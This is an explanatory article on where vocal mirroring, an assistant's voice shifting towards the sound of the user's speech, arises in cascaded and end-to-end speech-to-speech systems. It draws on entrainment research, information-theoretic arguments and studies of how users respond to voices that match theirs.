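# Where vocal mirroring arises in cascaded and end-to-end speech-to-speech AI models

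## What vocal mirroring is, and two ways to build a voice assistant

A voice assistant, such as ChatGPT's voice mode or Google's Gemini Live, is a program that people talk to and that answers aloud. In vocal mirroring, the assistant's speech shifts towards the sound of the user's speech. For example, the assistant talks faster when the user does, or lowers its voice when the user starts to murmur.

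Suppose a woman tells her voice assistant, "My sister moves to Canada on Friday." She speaks slowly and sadly, in a low voice, with a long pause before "Friday". Later she starts a new conversation and says the same words quickly and brightly. The assistant answers both times with "That's a big change. Are you helping her pack?", but it speaks faster and in a livelier tone the second time. Why would the two answers sound different when her words were the same?

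Her two recordings differ in prosody, which is how something is said (pitch, pace, loudness, rhythm and pauses), as distinct from the words. They share a timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable as one person's. The assistant also has a timbre, which somebody usually picks from a menu. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the launch post for the model that now runs ChatGPT's voice mode, mentions nine voices. Google offers developers more than 2,000, according to *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. Choosing a voice doesn't fix how fast, loudly or cheerfully the assistant speaks, so it can mirror the user's prosody while keeping the same timbre.

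If the livelier answer really is a response to her brighter voice, it is acoustic mirroring: vocal mirroring caused by the sound of the user's speech when the user's words are held fixed. (The "if" matters. These systems choose their output partly at random, so two answers to the very same recording will differ a little, and one pair of replies proves nothing.)

The user might say more: "My sister moves to Canada on Friday and I don't know what I'll do without her." A program that receives only the words can write back "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard", and a speech synthesiser that has learnt how people read such sentences will read this one softly and slowly. The assistant then sounds rather like its sad user, without using any information about how she sounded. This is text-mediated mirroring, in which the user's words shape the reply's words, which in turn shape how the synthesiser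 reads them. In ordinary use it is hard to tell from acoustic mirroring, because sad people mostly say sad things. This is why the earlier example uses one sentence spoken two ways.

In voice copying, the assistant speaks with the user's timbre instead of its assigned voice, so the woman hears her own voice asking whether she is helping to pack. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* recounts that OpenAI saw this on rare occasions while testing GPT-4o. Voice copying is a fault in an assistant, but it can be the goal in a translator. Google counts "the highest speaker similarity" among the strengths of its live translation model.

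"Mirroring" is also used more loosely of chatbots. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* uses the word for GPT-4o's way of forming emotional bonds with people and encouraging them. That kind of mirroring is mostly in what the model said, since a model can flatter someone even in a monotone.

### Mirroring and answering well

A man rings his bank about a missing payment, shouting and talking fast. A good agent answers more quietly and slowly than usual. The caller's tone has changed how the agent speaks, but the agent has moved away from that tone instead of copying it.

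The sad sentence about Canada is a poor test of this distinction, because a kind listener would answer it slowly and gently, and so would a crude device that measured the user's pace and loudness and matched them. Anger is a better test, because the device would copy it even though that is bad service. Showing acoustic mirroring therefore requires evidence that the sound of the user's speech changed the reply and that the change made the reply sound more like the user. An assistant could do the first without the second, and most people would probably prefer one that did.

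The direction can also vary between features. The bank's agent may speak quietly to the shouting man but still pick up some of his speed, to show that the matter is urgent. Mirroring is therefore a separate question for pitch, pace and loudness.

### What people do

People drift towards each other's way of speaking during a conversation. Speech researchers call this entrainment, or sometimes accommodation or alignment. It affects word choice and grammar as well as sound. Levitan (2014), in *Acoustic-Prosodic Entrainment in Human-Human and Human-Computer Dialogue*, studied loudness, pitch, speaking rate and three measures of voice quality. Two of the voice quality measures, jitter and shimmer, capture tiny irregularities from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. The third, the noise-to-harmonics ratio, roughly measures how hoarse or breathy a voice is. She found entrainment among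 speakers of American English and of Mandarin.

The reason people do this is less clear. According to Communication Accommodation Theory, speakers make their speech more alike to reduce the social distance between them, and less alike to increase it. The psychologists Chartrand and Bargh offer a rival account in which mirroring is nearly automatic, because perceiving a behaviour makes a person more likely to produce it. Levitan does not choose between these accounts, but she notes that earlier studies link entrainment with rapport, liking and success at shared tasks. Designers of talking machines find it attractive for this reason, though much of the evidence is correlational.

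Entrainment is also patchier than the word suggests. Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Identifying Entrainment in Task-Oriented Conversations*, analysed 917 short dialogues in which one person played a tourist asking about San Francisco and another played the agent with the answers. The dialogues lasted about three minutes on average, which is close to what people do with an assistant. They looked for three things:

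- **Proximity**, meaning that partners resemble each other more than people from different conversations do. They found it in pitch (its average, its maximum and its spread), in how much loudness varied, and in the harmonics-to-noise ratio. They did not find it in average loudness or speaking rate.
- **Convergence**, meaning that the gap between partners narrows from the first half of the conversation to the second. Only the variation in loudness showed it. On most other features the partners moved apart.
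- **Synchrony**, meaning that one speaker's changes track the other's from turn to turn. The agent's variation in loudness correlated at 0.55 with that of the user's previous turn. For speaking rate the correlation was about 0.01, which is nothing.

Some of the agreement in the harmonics-to-noise ratio might come from background noise, which lowers the ratio, since partners may have shared a noisy connection. Even setting this aside, human mirroring follows no single pattern, so anyone who expects an assistant to mirror "like a person" has to specify which feature it should mirror and over what length of time. Still, a model that learns to talk from recordings of people talking to each other could learn to mirror too, whether or not its developers want it to.

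### The cascade and the end-to-end model

Whether the habit can show up at all depends on how the user's voice travels through the machine. The older design is the cascade, a pipeline of three systems joined by text. A speech recogniser turns the user's audio *A* into a transcript *T*. A text language model reads the transcript and writes a reply *Y*. A text-to-speech system reads the reply aloud and produces the audio *R*:

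$$A \to T \to Y \to R$$

Each system receives only the previous one's output. If the recogniser transcribes both of the woman's recordings as "My sister moves to Canada on Friday.", the rest of the pipeline starts from the same text both times. The synthesiser sets how cheerful the reply sounds without receiving any of her audio.

A cascade is fine for many jobs. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls it a strong baseline but notes that it loses properties of the speaker, emotional state and prosody. The survey gives the example of sarcasm, where a listener can tell from the prosody that the speaker means the opposite of the words. Cascades also have weaknesses unrelated to tone. If the recogniser gets a word wrong, the language model bases its reply on the error, and because the systems run one after another, the user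 has to wait for all of them.

An end-to-end model takes in speech and produces speech without handing a transcript between separate systems. In the general scheme that Arora and colleagues set out, an encoder first turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, or of numbers from a fixed codebook. A sequence model, which works much as a text language model does, then generates the next small piece of the reply, adds it to what it has generated so far, and repeats. A decoder turns the finished pieces back into a waveform. Some of these models generate text alongside the sound, so there are two versions to write down:

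$$A \to R \qquad \text{or} \qquad A \to (Y, R)$$

A raw waveform contains both the words and how they are spoken. In an end-to-end system, whatever the encoder keeps of the user's pitch and pace therefore reaches the model that also sets the pitch and pace of the answer.

The question for both designs can now be put in one line: does *R* still depend on *A* once *T* is fixed? In the notation of probability, it asks whether

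$$p(R \mid A, T) = p(R \mid T)$$

The left side is the spread of replies the system would give to one particular recording. The right side is the spread of replies across every way of saying the same words. If the two are equal for every recording, then once you know the words, knowing how the woman spoke doesn't help you predict how the assistant will sound. In a plain cascade they are equal by construction. The equality can fail in cascades that send a note about the user's tone along with the transcript. In an end-to-end model, the equality may or may not hold, since the model can detect how the user sounds and still answer in the even tone it uses for everyone, if its training rewarded that. If an end-to-end model produces no transcript, *T* is the words the user spoke, which an experimenter keeps the same while changing the delivery.

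Many assistants wait for a silence before they answer, so when a reply starts depends on the user's audio even in a cascade. *R* here means only how the reply sounds, not when it starts. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-Live that the models can follow "pauses, interruptions, and changes in pace" and decide whether to respond or keep listening. This claim is about when the models speak, but a reader could easily take it to mean that they match the user's pace, which would be mirroring.

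### The systems in question

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade of a speech-to-text model, a large language model and a text-to-speech model. OpenAI says this design lost information and made responses "slow and stilted". It remained in use under the name Standard Voice Mode.

OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the *GPT-4o System Card* focuses on speech-to-speech use. Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature that grew out of GPT-4o, instead processed and generated audio within a single model. It still worked in turns, answering only after the user stopped speaking.

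Moshi, from the research laboratory Kyutai, also dates from 2024. Kyutai described it as the first real-time "full-duplex" spoken language model, meaning that it can receive and produce speech at the same time. Arora and colleagues class it among the models that handle text and speech jointly, so it belongs with the second version of the end-to-end scheme. Far fewer people have talked to Moshi than to ChatGPT, but others have built on it, including Nvidia, which released PersonaPlex with open weights in January 2026.

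Google's recent voice models are also end-to-end, as far as outsiders can tell. NewsBricks' *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking Debuts With Advanced Voice* describes Gemini 3.8 Live, which Google launched on 15 September 2026, as a "native-audio" family, the usual label for models that take in and produce sound themselves. Gemini 4 Live followed on 2 December, according to Mediasat's *Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (2026). Google's own post reports that the new model starts to answer in 0.39 seconds, down from over a second for its predecessor, and scores 79.6% on Tau Voice v2, a benchmark for voice agents. These figures don't measure whether the model's voice changes with the user's.

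On 8 July 2026, OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live as ChatGPT's default. GPT-Live is full-duplex and keeps talking while it sends harder questions to a separate model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. Some of an answer's content may therefore come from one model and its sound from another. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes GPT-Live as speech in, speech out, and reports that OpenAI has not disclosed details of its architecture. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it includes a text stage.

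The GPT-Live-1.1 update began reaching ChatGPT users on 15 October, along with a smaller version called Quip, according to Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026). Developers got access to GPT-Live-1.1 on 19 November, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, which also lists competitors such as Grok Voice 3.0 and Phonic 1.

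OpenAI plans to retire ChatGPT's older voice modes, Standard and Advanced, on 11 December 2026, according to *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026). Advanced will remain available for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live supports them. Standard is ChatGPT's cascaded mode, so after it is retired there will no longer be an easy way to play the same recording to both designs within one product and listen for a difference.

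## What a transcript carries from the user's voice to the reply

In a plain cascade, such as ChatGPT's outgoing Standard mode, the woman's voice can affect the reply only through the transcript, which omits most of it. *Prosody-Based Automatic Segmentation of Speech into Sentences and Topics* points out that timing and pitch patterns are lost when a recogniser turns speech into a simple stream of words. Loudness and timbre are lost too. The transcript keeps the words in order, along with whatever punctuation, hesitations and spellings the recogniser writes.

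The transcript goes no further than the language model, so a detail in it can affect how the reply sounds only by changing the reply's wording.

In the last stage, the synthesiser has to add the pitch, pace and loudness that speech requires and written text lacks. It determines them from the text of the reply, the voice the user picked from the menu, and some randomness.

### The independence argument

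The three stages can be written as one formula for the probability that a recording *A* leads to a particular spoken reply *R*:

$$p(R \mid A) = \sum_{T}\sum_{Y} p(T \mid A)\, p(Y \mid T)\, p(R \mid Y)$$

As before, *T* is the transcript and *Y* the text of the reply. Multiplying the three factors gives the probability of one route from *A* to *R*, and the sums add up all the routes. The recording appears only in the first factor. Once you know which transcript the recogniser wrote, that factor drops out:

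$$p(R \mid A, T) = \sum_{Y} p(Y \mid T)\, p(R \mid Y) = p(R \mid T)$$

This is why the equality holds in a plain cascade by construction. (In a longer conversation *T* has to include the transcripts of earlier turns, because the language model reads those too. The argument stays the same.)

Information theory turns this into a ceiling. The mutual information *I(A;R)*, measured in bits, is the amount by which hearing the reply reduces your uncertainty about the recording. The data-processing inequality puts a limit on it:

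$$I(A;R) \le I(A;T)$$

A later stage can't restore what an earlier stage discarded. Someone who hears only the assistant's answers can't learn more about how the woman spoke than someone who reads the transcripts. A more expressive synthesiser can put more feeling into the reply, but it receives no more information about what she felt.

Now suppose that the recogniser transcribes both of her recordings as "My sister moves to Canada on Friday." If only text passes between the stages, the language model samples its reply from the same distribution each time, and the synthesiser samples its reading of any given reply from the same distribution too. The bright recording may get the livelier answer by chance, but over many repetitions the two sets of answers will sound alike on average. Acoustic mirroring is therefore impossible under these conditions.

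The second condition is the weaker one. Call the words she spoke *W*. With the words held fixed, her delivery can affect the reply only as far as it affects the transcript:

$$I(A;R \mid W) \le I(A;T \mid W)$$

The right side would be zero if a recogniser always wrote the same text for the same words. Real recognisers don't.

### How delivery changes the transcript

If the pause before "Friday" contained an "um", including it in the transcript would tell the language model something about how she spoke, but speech recognisers usually leave it out. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, tested a recent recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, and found that it transcribed only 6.6% of the "uh"s and "um"s in recorded meetings. It transcribed 22.9% in a second set of recordings, in which one speaker reads conversational transcripts aloud.

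The recogniser does register most of these sounds internally. Kim fitted a simple statistical read-out to the values inside Qwen3-ASR while it was transcribing, and used it to insert the missing fillers without changing any other word. This raised the share of fillers that appeared in the meeting transcripts to 74.0%. Kim concedes that part of the increase may come from the fitting, but much of the evidence for an "um" evidently reaches the recogniser and is left out only when it produces text.

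Whether a transcript keeps the user's stumbles depends partly on transcription style. Some transcribers write down every stumble and others remove them, and large speech recognisers learn from both. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, trained versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on different mixtures of the two styles. When between 15% and 85% of the training transcripts were verbatim, the model sometimes kept stumbles and sometimes dropped them, and the user could not control which. The same hesitation may therefore be transcribed as "um", as "uuumm" or not at all.

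Developers can sometimes choose how verbatim a transcript is. *Reverb* (2024) describes a recogniser with a setting for this, which writes "and and if you if you try and understand" at one end and "and if you try and understand" at the other. Whisper has no such setting. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that a suitable prompt makes Whisper more likely to keep fillers, but often makes it invent words too. Two cascades with the same language model and synthesiser could therefore differ in how much of a user's hesitancy reaches the reply.

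Spelling can also carry a little of the user's voice. Kim had to correct for transcripts of the same speech that differed in spelling, such as "gonna" in one and "going to" in another. A recogniser that keeps "gonna" or a dialect form passes on some of the speaker's casualness or accent, and the language model may reply in a similar style.

The pitch of a user's voice has a small effect on how well punctuation can be predicted, since a rising voice can turn a statement into a question. *Multimodal Semi-supervised Learning Framework for Punctuation Prediction in Conversational Speech* (2020) compared a punctuation predictor that used only the words with versions that also used pitch. For question marks, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added marks, rose from 78.4 to 80.4 in the better version with pitch. The gain was small because most questions could already be identified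 from the words alone, as with the word order in "Is she leaving".

There is less evidence on exclamation marks, which matter more here. *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR for Punctuation Prediction and Topic Modeling* (2023) describes an evaluation that grouped them with full stops, so its results can't show how often a bright voice leads to an exclamation mark in the transcript.

Shouting and mumbling also change the transcript by causing mistakes. Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *BERSting at the Screams*, had 98 actors speak, shout and scream nonsense phrases such as "zebra cats walking on lamps" into their phones at home. One version of Whisper had a word error rate of 37.39% on the shouted clips and 23.29% on the rest. The actors used the same phrases for every emotion and loudness, so the wording can't explain the gap. Both rates are inflated because nonsense gives a recogniser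 no context to use and some of the phones were in another room. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper returned nothing for some speakers with dementia who spoke in a low voice.

Recognition errors make the reply depend on the user's delivery, but they convey mood poorly. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that, in one set of recordings, the recogniser made fewer errors on angry speech (22.8%) than on neutral speech (36.3%), perhaps because more of the neutral utterances were short. A garbled transcript therefore gives a language model little reason to infer that someone is shouting. The model is more likely to reply "Sorry, I didn't catch that", which the synthesiser reads in a mild, apologetic voice, so the shouting changes how the assistant sounds without bringing it closer to a shout.

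Timing is the remaining way the user's voice can affect the reply, and it doesn't depend on the transcript. In *X-Talk* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an open-source framework for building cascades, a detector on the user's device notices when the user is speaking and sends markers to the server alongside the audio. These markers can affect both when the assistant replies and what it says. If the detector mistakes the long pause before "Friday" for the end of the turn, the language model has to answer "My sister moves to Canada on". A developer could also add the length of the pause, or a label for the user's emotion, to the language model's prompt, but the pipeline would then no longer be a plain cascade.

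### Upset people use upset words

These leaks are all limited. In everyday use, a cascade that seems to pick up its user's mood is probably getting it from the words (text-mediated mirroring).

Words reveal quite a lot about a speaker's mood and much less about their gender, accent or age. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) trained a model on transcripts alone and then asked it about the people in a set of recordings. It scored 54.1% on emotion, 38.3% on gender, 30.5% on accent and 29.6% on age. Its average across the four was 38.1%, compared with 64.8% for a version that also received prosody. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) uses the term "acoustic surplus" for the information about a given question that the audio has and the transcript lacks. This surplus is close to zero for the topic of a news story and should be large for sarcasm and emotion, though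 in Billa's tests a cascade still assigned 51.8% of lines from the sitcom *Friends* to the correct one of seven emotion categories.

Language models also pick up their users' wording. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in real ChatGPT conversations. For a given kind of word, she took the probability that a reply contains it when the user's message did, and subtracted the probability that a reply contains it at all:

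$$P(\text{in reply} \mid \text{in message}) - P(\text{in reply})$$

ChatGPT scored 0.442 on common nouns and its users scored 0.141, which is close to how people score with each other. Some of ChatGPT's noun score must come from the shared topic, since an answer about a file will mention a file. But ChatGPT also scored about twice as high as its users on function words such as pronouns and articles (0.068 against 0.035), which depend less on the topic. The conversations involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions were often closer to human levels than models without that training, which tended to mirror users too much.

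Replies to distressed people come close to sharing both their vocabulary and their mood. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that such replies tend to open by paraphrasing what the person wrote and validating their feelings. A template that starts this way and moves on to advice fitted 88.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's responses, compared with 61.0% of those by humans. In a voice assistant, the text given to the synthesiser would then begin with a version of the user's own sad sentence. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likeable chatbots are, rewards similar replies to happy users. Its top mark for answering "I finally got into MIT!" goes to "perfect emotional mirroring", so training a model to do well on the test would teach it this habit.

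Anger may work differently. In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, Bardol (2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4 in positive, neutral and negative tones, and only 11.5% of the negative versions got a negative answer. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 rated its own answers and the rating measured whether an answer took an affirmative or negative position on the question, which is closer to agreement than to mood. Still, a model that has learnt to soothe people will answer an angry message with calm words, and the synthesiser will read them calmly. The shouting bank customer would then hear a quiet voice, even though the system had no information about how loud he was.

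### How a synthesiser gets a tone from plain text

Older synthesisers used rules to set intonation. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) describes one that applies different pitch, volume and duration curves depending on whether a sentence ends in a full stop, an exclamation mark or a question mark. Such a system would give "I'm so sorry." and "I'm so happy." the same intonation because both end in a full stop.

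Modern synthesisers learn how a text's meaning affects its delivery from recordings paired with their texts. *PRESENT* (2024) outlines an approach in which a language model first converts each piece of the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The synthesiser takes these embeddings as part of its input and learns to reproduce how the recorded speaker said the sentence. If speakers tend to say delighted things faster and at a higher pitch, the synthesiser learns to associate embeddings of that kind with fast, high speech, without anyone labelling the recordings as happy. It then makes a new sentence such as "this is interesting!" sound excited.

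Punctuation and emojis in a transcript can still change how a synthesiser speaks. *Speech is More Than Words* (2024) found by trial and error that, with OpenAI's synthesiser, asterisks around a word added emphasis, extra question marks helped produce a questioning intonation, and emojis at both ends of a sentence made it sound emotional or polite. These methods were unreliable, so the team generated six versions of each line and filtered them. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) is a harder test because it forbids such markers in its emotional passages, so the synthesiser has to infer the emotion from the wording.

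Suppose instead that the recogniser transcribes the woman's recordings differently. The bright one becomes "My sister moves to Canada on Friday!" and the sad one becomes "My sister moves to Canada on, um, Friday." The language model might answer the first with "Oh, how exciting! Is she all packed?" and the second with "That's a big change. How are you feeling about it?" The synthesiser would probably read the first reply quickly and brightly and the second slowly and gently. Her words were the same apart from the "um", so the exclamation mark has produced acoustic mirroring in a system that passes on only text. The independence argument rules out a difference in how the system replies to two recordings only when their transcripts are identical.

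The limit is still strong. The choice between a full stop and an exclamation mark conveys at most one bit. That bit can switch the whole reply from sober to jubilant, because the inequality limits the amount of information, not the size of its effect. But if the user had sounded twice as delighted, the recogniser would have written the same "!", and the synthesiser could not have matched the difference.

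## Pipelines that pass on tone as well as text

An exclamation mark can't convey how delighted the woman sounded, but a developer can add a part to the cascade that does. Such an addition is a side channel, meaning any information about the user's voice that a cascade passes on besides the transcript. If *S* stands for that information, the recording now affects the reply through both:

$$A \to (T, S) \to R$$

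Two recordings with the same transcript can then get replies that sound different on average, so acoustic mirroring becomes possible. The data-processing inequality still sets a limit:

$$I(A;R \mid T) \le I(A;S \mid T)$$

Anything the assistant's voice picks up from the user's beyond the transcript must have passed through *S*. A developer can record *S*, change or remove it, and listen for changes in the assistant's voice. How much the developer can learn this way depends on whether *S* is a few measurements, a label in words, or audio.

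### Measuring the user's voice and matching it

In 2016 Levitan, Beňuš and colleagues, in *Implementing acoustic-prosodic entrainment in a conversational avatar*, described a side channel made of measurements, which fits onto an existing cascade. It works in four steps:

1. While the recogniser transcribes the user's utterance, a script in the speech analysis program Praat measures its average loudness in decibels and its average pitch in hertz. The speaking rate comes from the audio or from a count of the syllables in the transcript. All this takes less time than the transcription, so the user doesn't wait any longer.
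2. For each feature it is meant to match, the algorithm takes the user's value as the target for the reply.
3. It compares the target with the range in which the synthesised voice sounds normal, which the developers have worked out beforehand. If the target falls outside the range, the algorithm uses the nearest limit. A user who whispers therefore gets a quiet reply, but still an audible one.
4. It adds the targets to the text of the reply as markup tags, which the synthesiser follows. Alternatively, Praat can alter the audio after synthesis.

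The language model plays no part in this. It writes the same reply as before, and the tags change how the synthesiser reads it.

The synthesisers followed the tags fairly well. The correlation between target and actual speaking rate was over 0.70 for all three that the team tried, and the correlation for loudness was over 0.90 in the only one tested for it. The features also interfered with each other. When Praat changed the speaking rate, the pitch sometimes shifted by tens of hertz, so an assistant that matches only its user's pace may also seem to adjust its pitch in response.

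Copying the user's values outright makes little sense for pitch if the user has a high voice and the assistant has a deep one. Gálvez, Gravano and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical study of the effect of acoustic-prosodic entrainment*, copied changes instead:

$$\psi = d \cdot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\bar{x}}$$

Here *x* is a feature's value in the user's latest utterance, and $\bar{x}$ is the user's own average from an earlier stretch of conversation. The result, *ψ*, is the percentage by which the synthesiser changes its default voice. The developer sets *d* to 1 to make the voice follow the user, to 0 to keep it steady, or to −1 to move it the opposite way. To keep the voice natural, the team capped the changes at 25% for speaking rate, 10% for pitch and 5% for loudness in decibels.

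Suppose the woman normally speaks four syllables a second. "My sister moves to Canada on Friday" has eleven syllables. If she says it brightly in 2.5 seconds, her rate is 4.4 syllables a second and the assistant speeds up by 10%. If she says it sadly in four seconds, her rate is 31% below her average, and the assistant slows down by the maximum of 25%. The system measures from the start of the first word to the end of the last, so the long pause before "Friday" lowers her measured rate and is part of the reason the assistant slows down.

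In this system, *d* is the mirroring slope, the change in a feature of the reply per unit change in the same feature of the user's speech. The slope is zero beyond the caps. Anyone with access to the code can see whether the assistant should mirror the user, in which features and how strongly.

### How people react to a matching voice

Levitan and colleagues tested whether people would trust a voice more if it matched theirs. In their version of the card game Go Fish, the player had to ask one of two avatars for advice on every turn. They warned players that one avatar gave bad advice more often than the other, but an algorithm kept the advice about equally good so that players would rely on the voices.

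Nineteen people played in American English. One avatar matched the player's speaking rate and loudness, and the other picked random values from a natural-sounding range. Players trusted the matching avatar more (p < 0.001) and were less likely to call its voice annoying. But a voice that changes speed and loudness at random may be annoying in itself, so the result could have little to do with matching.

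The Spanish and Slovak versions had better controls, though they adapted only the speaking rate and had 10 to 14 players per condition. Matching the player's rate had no significant effect compared with keeping the avatar's default rate. Players asked the matching avatar for advice less often than one that shifted its rate in the opposite direction from theirs, and this difference was significant in Slovak (p < 0.05) and borderline in Spanish (p < 0.1).

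In a larger Slovak study, *Prosodic entrainment and trust in human-computer interaction* (Beňuš, Trnka and colleagues, 2018), 32 people played a young wizard whose two owl-like helpers gave conflicting advice. One helper's pitch, loudness and speaking rate moved with the player's, and the other's moved the opposite way. In pilot tests the players' voices varied so little that the helpers sounded almost the same, so the team exaggerated the changes. For example, a 1–3% shift in the player's voice became a 7% shift in the helper's. Players more often followed the advice of the helper that moved away from them, and most of the effect came from the 18 women.

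*Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent* (Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues, 2026) slightly overstates this result by citing it as a finding that female users preferred avatars that moved away from their speech. The women did follow advice more from the helper whose voice moved away from theirs, but they showed no preference when the researchers asked whose voice they liked better, even though the helpers differed only in voice. Because both helpers adapted to the player, with no steady-voiced helper for comparison, the study can't show whether the women liked the one that moved away or disliked the one that matched.

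Gálvez and colleagues did include steady helpers when they ran the card game with 98 speakers of Argentine Spanish. They ran it in four rounds and changed the helpers' behavior between rounds. In the first round, players chose a helper that matched only their speaking rate on 43% of turns, less often than a steady one. When the team pooled all the games that included a steady helper, the effect of speaking rate disappeared. Matching loudness made players more likely to go back to the same helper, by about 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra matching. Matching pitch made them less likely to go back, by about 2.8 points, though the evidence was weak (p < 0.1). For comparison, a bad tip lowered the chance by about 16 points.

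In the last round, the team used these earlier results to design a helper that followed the player's pitch and loudness but moved away from their speaking rate. Players chose it on 47% of turns when the other helper did the reverse, and on 46% when the other helper was steady. Neither figure differs significantly from chance, and the experiments found no form of matching that people reliably like.

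Moving away from the user can also reduce shouting. Gálvez and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Fandrianto and Eskenazi in which a telephone-style information system did this by lowering its own volume when the user shouted. This is the bank agent's behaviour written as a rule, with *d* set to −1 for loudness.

### Emotion and style labels

No single setting of *d* suits every user. A system that matches the user's voice will shout back at the bank's customer, and one that shifts its voice in the opposite direction will answer the sad woman quickly and brightly. To treat them differently, the system has to infer something about what their voices mean.

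One solution is to turn the user's tone into words. A recogniser assigns the recording a label such as "sad" or "angry". The language model receives the label along with the transcript, then generates a reply and instructions for how the synthesiser should deliver it.

X-Talk, the framework by Liu and colleagues, has components for passing on tone as well as text, including emotion2vec, which recognises emotion in speech, and a captioning model that describes sounds in ordinary language. To capture the user's surroundings, X-Talk runs the captioner at fixed intervals on the last 15 seconds of audio and adds the description to the language model's standing instructions. The language model can also change the emotion of the assistant's voice. If the synthesiser has emotion controls, the language model adjusts their numerical values. Otherwise, X-Talk switches between stored recordings of the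 same voice in different moods, and the synthesiser imitates the chosen one.

If the label "sad" arrives with the sentence about Canada, the language model might write "Are you going to miss her?" instead of "Is she all packed?" and also instruct the synthesiser to use a gentle voice. The label can affect how the reply sounds through both the reply's wording and the instruction to the synthesiser. Both effects count as acoustic mirroring if they make the assistant sound more like the woman did.

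For the bank's customer, the language model could receive the label "angry" and instruct the synthesiser to use a calm voice. A developer who logs the labels and the voice instructions can tell whether a badly judged reply came from a wrong label or from a poor response to a correct one. Adding "match the user's mood" to the prompt could make the same system mirror anger, without any change to the recogniser or the synthesiser.

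There is little evidence on how well X-Talk responds to tone. Liu and colleagues describe the emotion switch as a response to the content of what the user says, so it could depend mostly on her words. Their experiments measure only speed. With its default models, X-Talk took 272 milliseconds to start answering a five-second utterance in English, not counting the half-second of silence it needs to detect that the user has finished. It is this fast partly because it runs captioning and speaker identification alongside the main pipeline, so the reply doesn't wait for them. If a developer obtained the description of the user's tone in the same way, the reply might rely on how she sounded before her latest sentence.

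Labels are also coarse. A recogniser that chooses among seven emotions passes on at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits per utterance. If it gives mild disappointment and despair the same label, the rest of the system can tell them apart only from the words. An intensity score would help, as would more detailed labels like those in *CapTalk* (2026), a synthesiser that plans the emotion, tone, pitch, energy and speaking rate of each turn in a dialogue before generating the audio. A label that includes "high pitch, fast" resembles a rounded version of Levitan's measurements.

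### Synthesisers that take in the earlier audio

A developer can avoid choosing features or labels by giving the synthesiser the audio of the conversation so far. The synthesiser learns from recorded dialogues how a turn tends to sound given the one before it. The idea is older than today's voice assistants. *End-to-End Text-to-Speech Based on Latent Representation of Speaking Styles Using Spontaneous Dialogue* (2022) mentions earlier work that predicted an utterance's style from the spectrogram of the previous utterance, a representation of how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time.

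A clear case is GPT-Talker, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Generative Expressive Conversational Speech Synthesis*. It deals with conversations between a user and an agent, and its input includes the user's audio. The text of the agent's next reply is already fixed, as it would be in a cascade once the language model has finished. If $x_i$ is the text of turn *i* and $a_i$ is its audio, GPT-Talker predicts the audio of turn *N* like this:

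$$\hat{a}_N = f(x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \ldots, x_{N-1}, a_{N-1}, x_N)$$

GPT-Talker takes in text as phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and audio as tokens, numbers from a fixed codebook that each stand for a short slice of sound. It derives the audio tokens from HuBERT, a model that learns from speech without transcripts. According to Liu, Hu and colleagues, such tokens keep enough of the speaker's manner for a classifier to recognise emotions from them. GPT-Talker also keeps repeated tokens instead of merging them, so a drawn-out vowel takes more tokens than a short one and the sequence preserves the user's pace.

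A model similar to GPT processes the whole sequence and predicts tokens for the reply. A second model turns these tokens into sound, using the text of the reply and a separate recording that supplies the agent's timbre. Information about the user's prosody therefore reaches the part that sets the agent's prosody, although the language model that wrote the reply may have received only text.

Whether the assistant then mirrors the user depends on the training data. GPT-Talker learnt about conversation from 236 hours of dialogue, some from television series and some from volunteers improvising around scripts. A model can learn to get louder when the user does if speakers in the data usually respond that way, or to stay calm if the data contain enough speakers who stay patient. Developers don't have to specify either behaviour, and the model has no explicit parameter *d* that they could look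 up.

The evaluation of GPT-Talker doesn't show which of these it learnt. Thirty listeners rated how well the emotion in its speech suited the conversation. On a set of everyday English dialogues, it averaged 3.91, compared with 3.59 for the best of three rival systems and 4.50 for the real recordings. Its pitch was also closer to that of the recordings. But a reply can match the recording without sounding like the previous speaker. The rival systems also differed from GPT-Talker in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the user's audio.

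*COT-TTS* (Bian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes some of this process readable. Its model takes the audio of the preceding dialogue, the text of the next line, and a separate recording for the timbre. Before generating speech, it writes a transcript of the dialogue with emotion tags, then an explanation of how the line should sound, including points such as the line's purpose and how the speaker's emotions have developed. It also predicts the line's duration and intensity. A developer can read and edit this plan, much as with X-Talk's labels. The plan may be incomplete, though, because the model also has the audio and could use cues from it that the plan leaves out.

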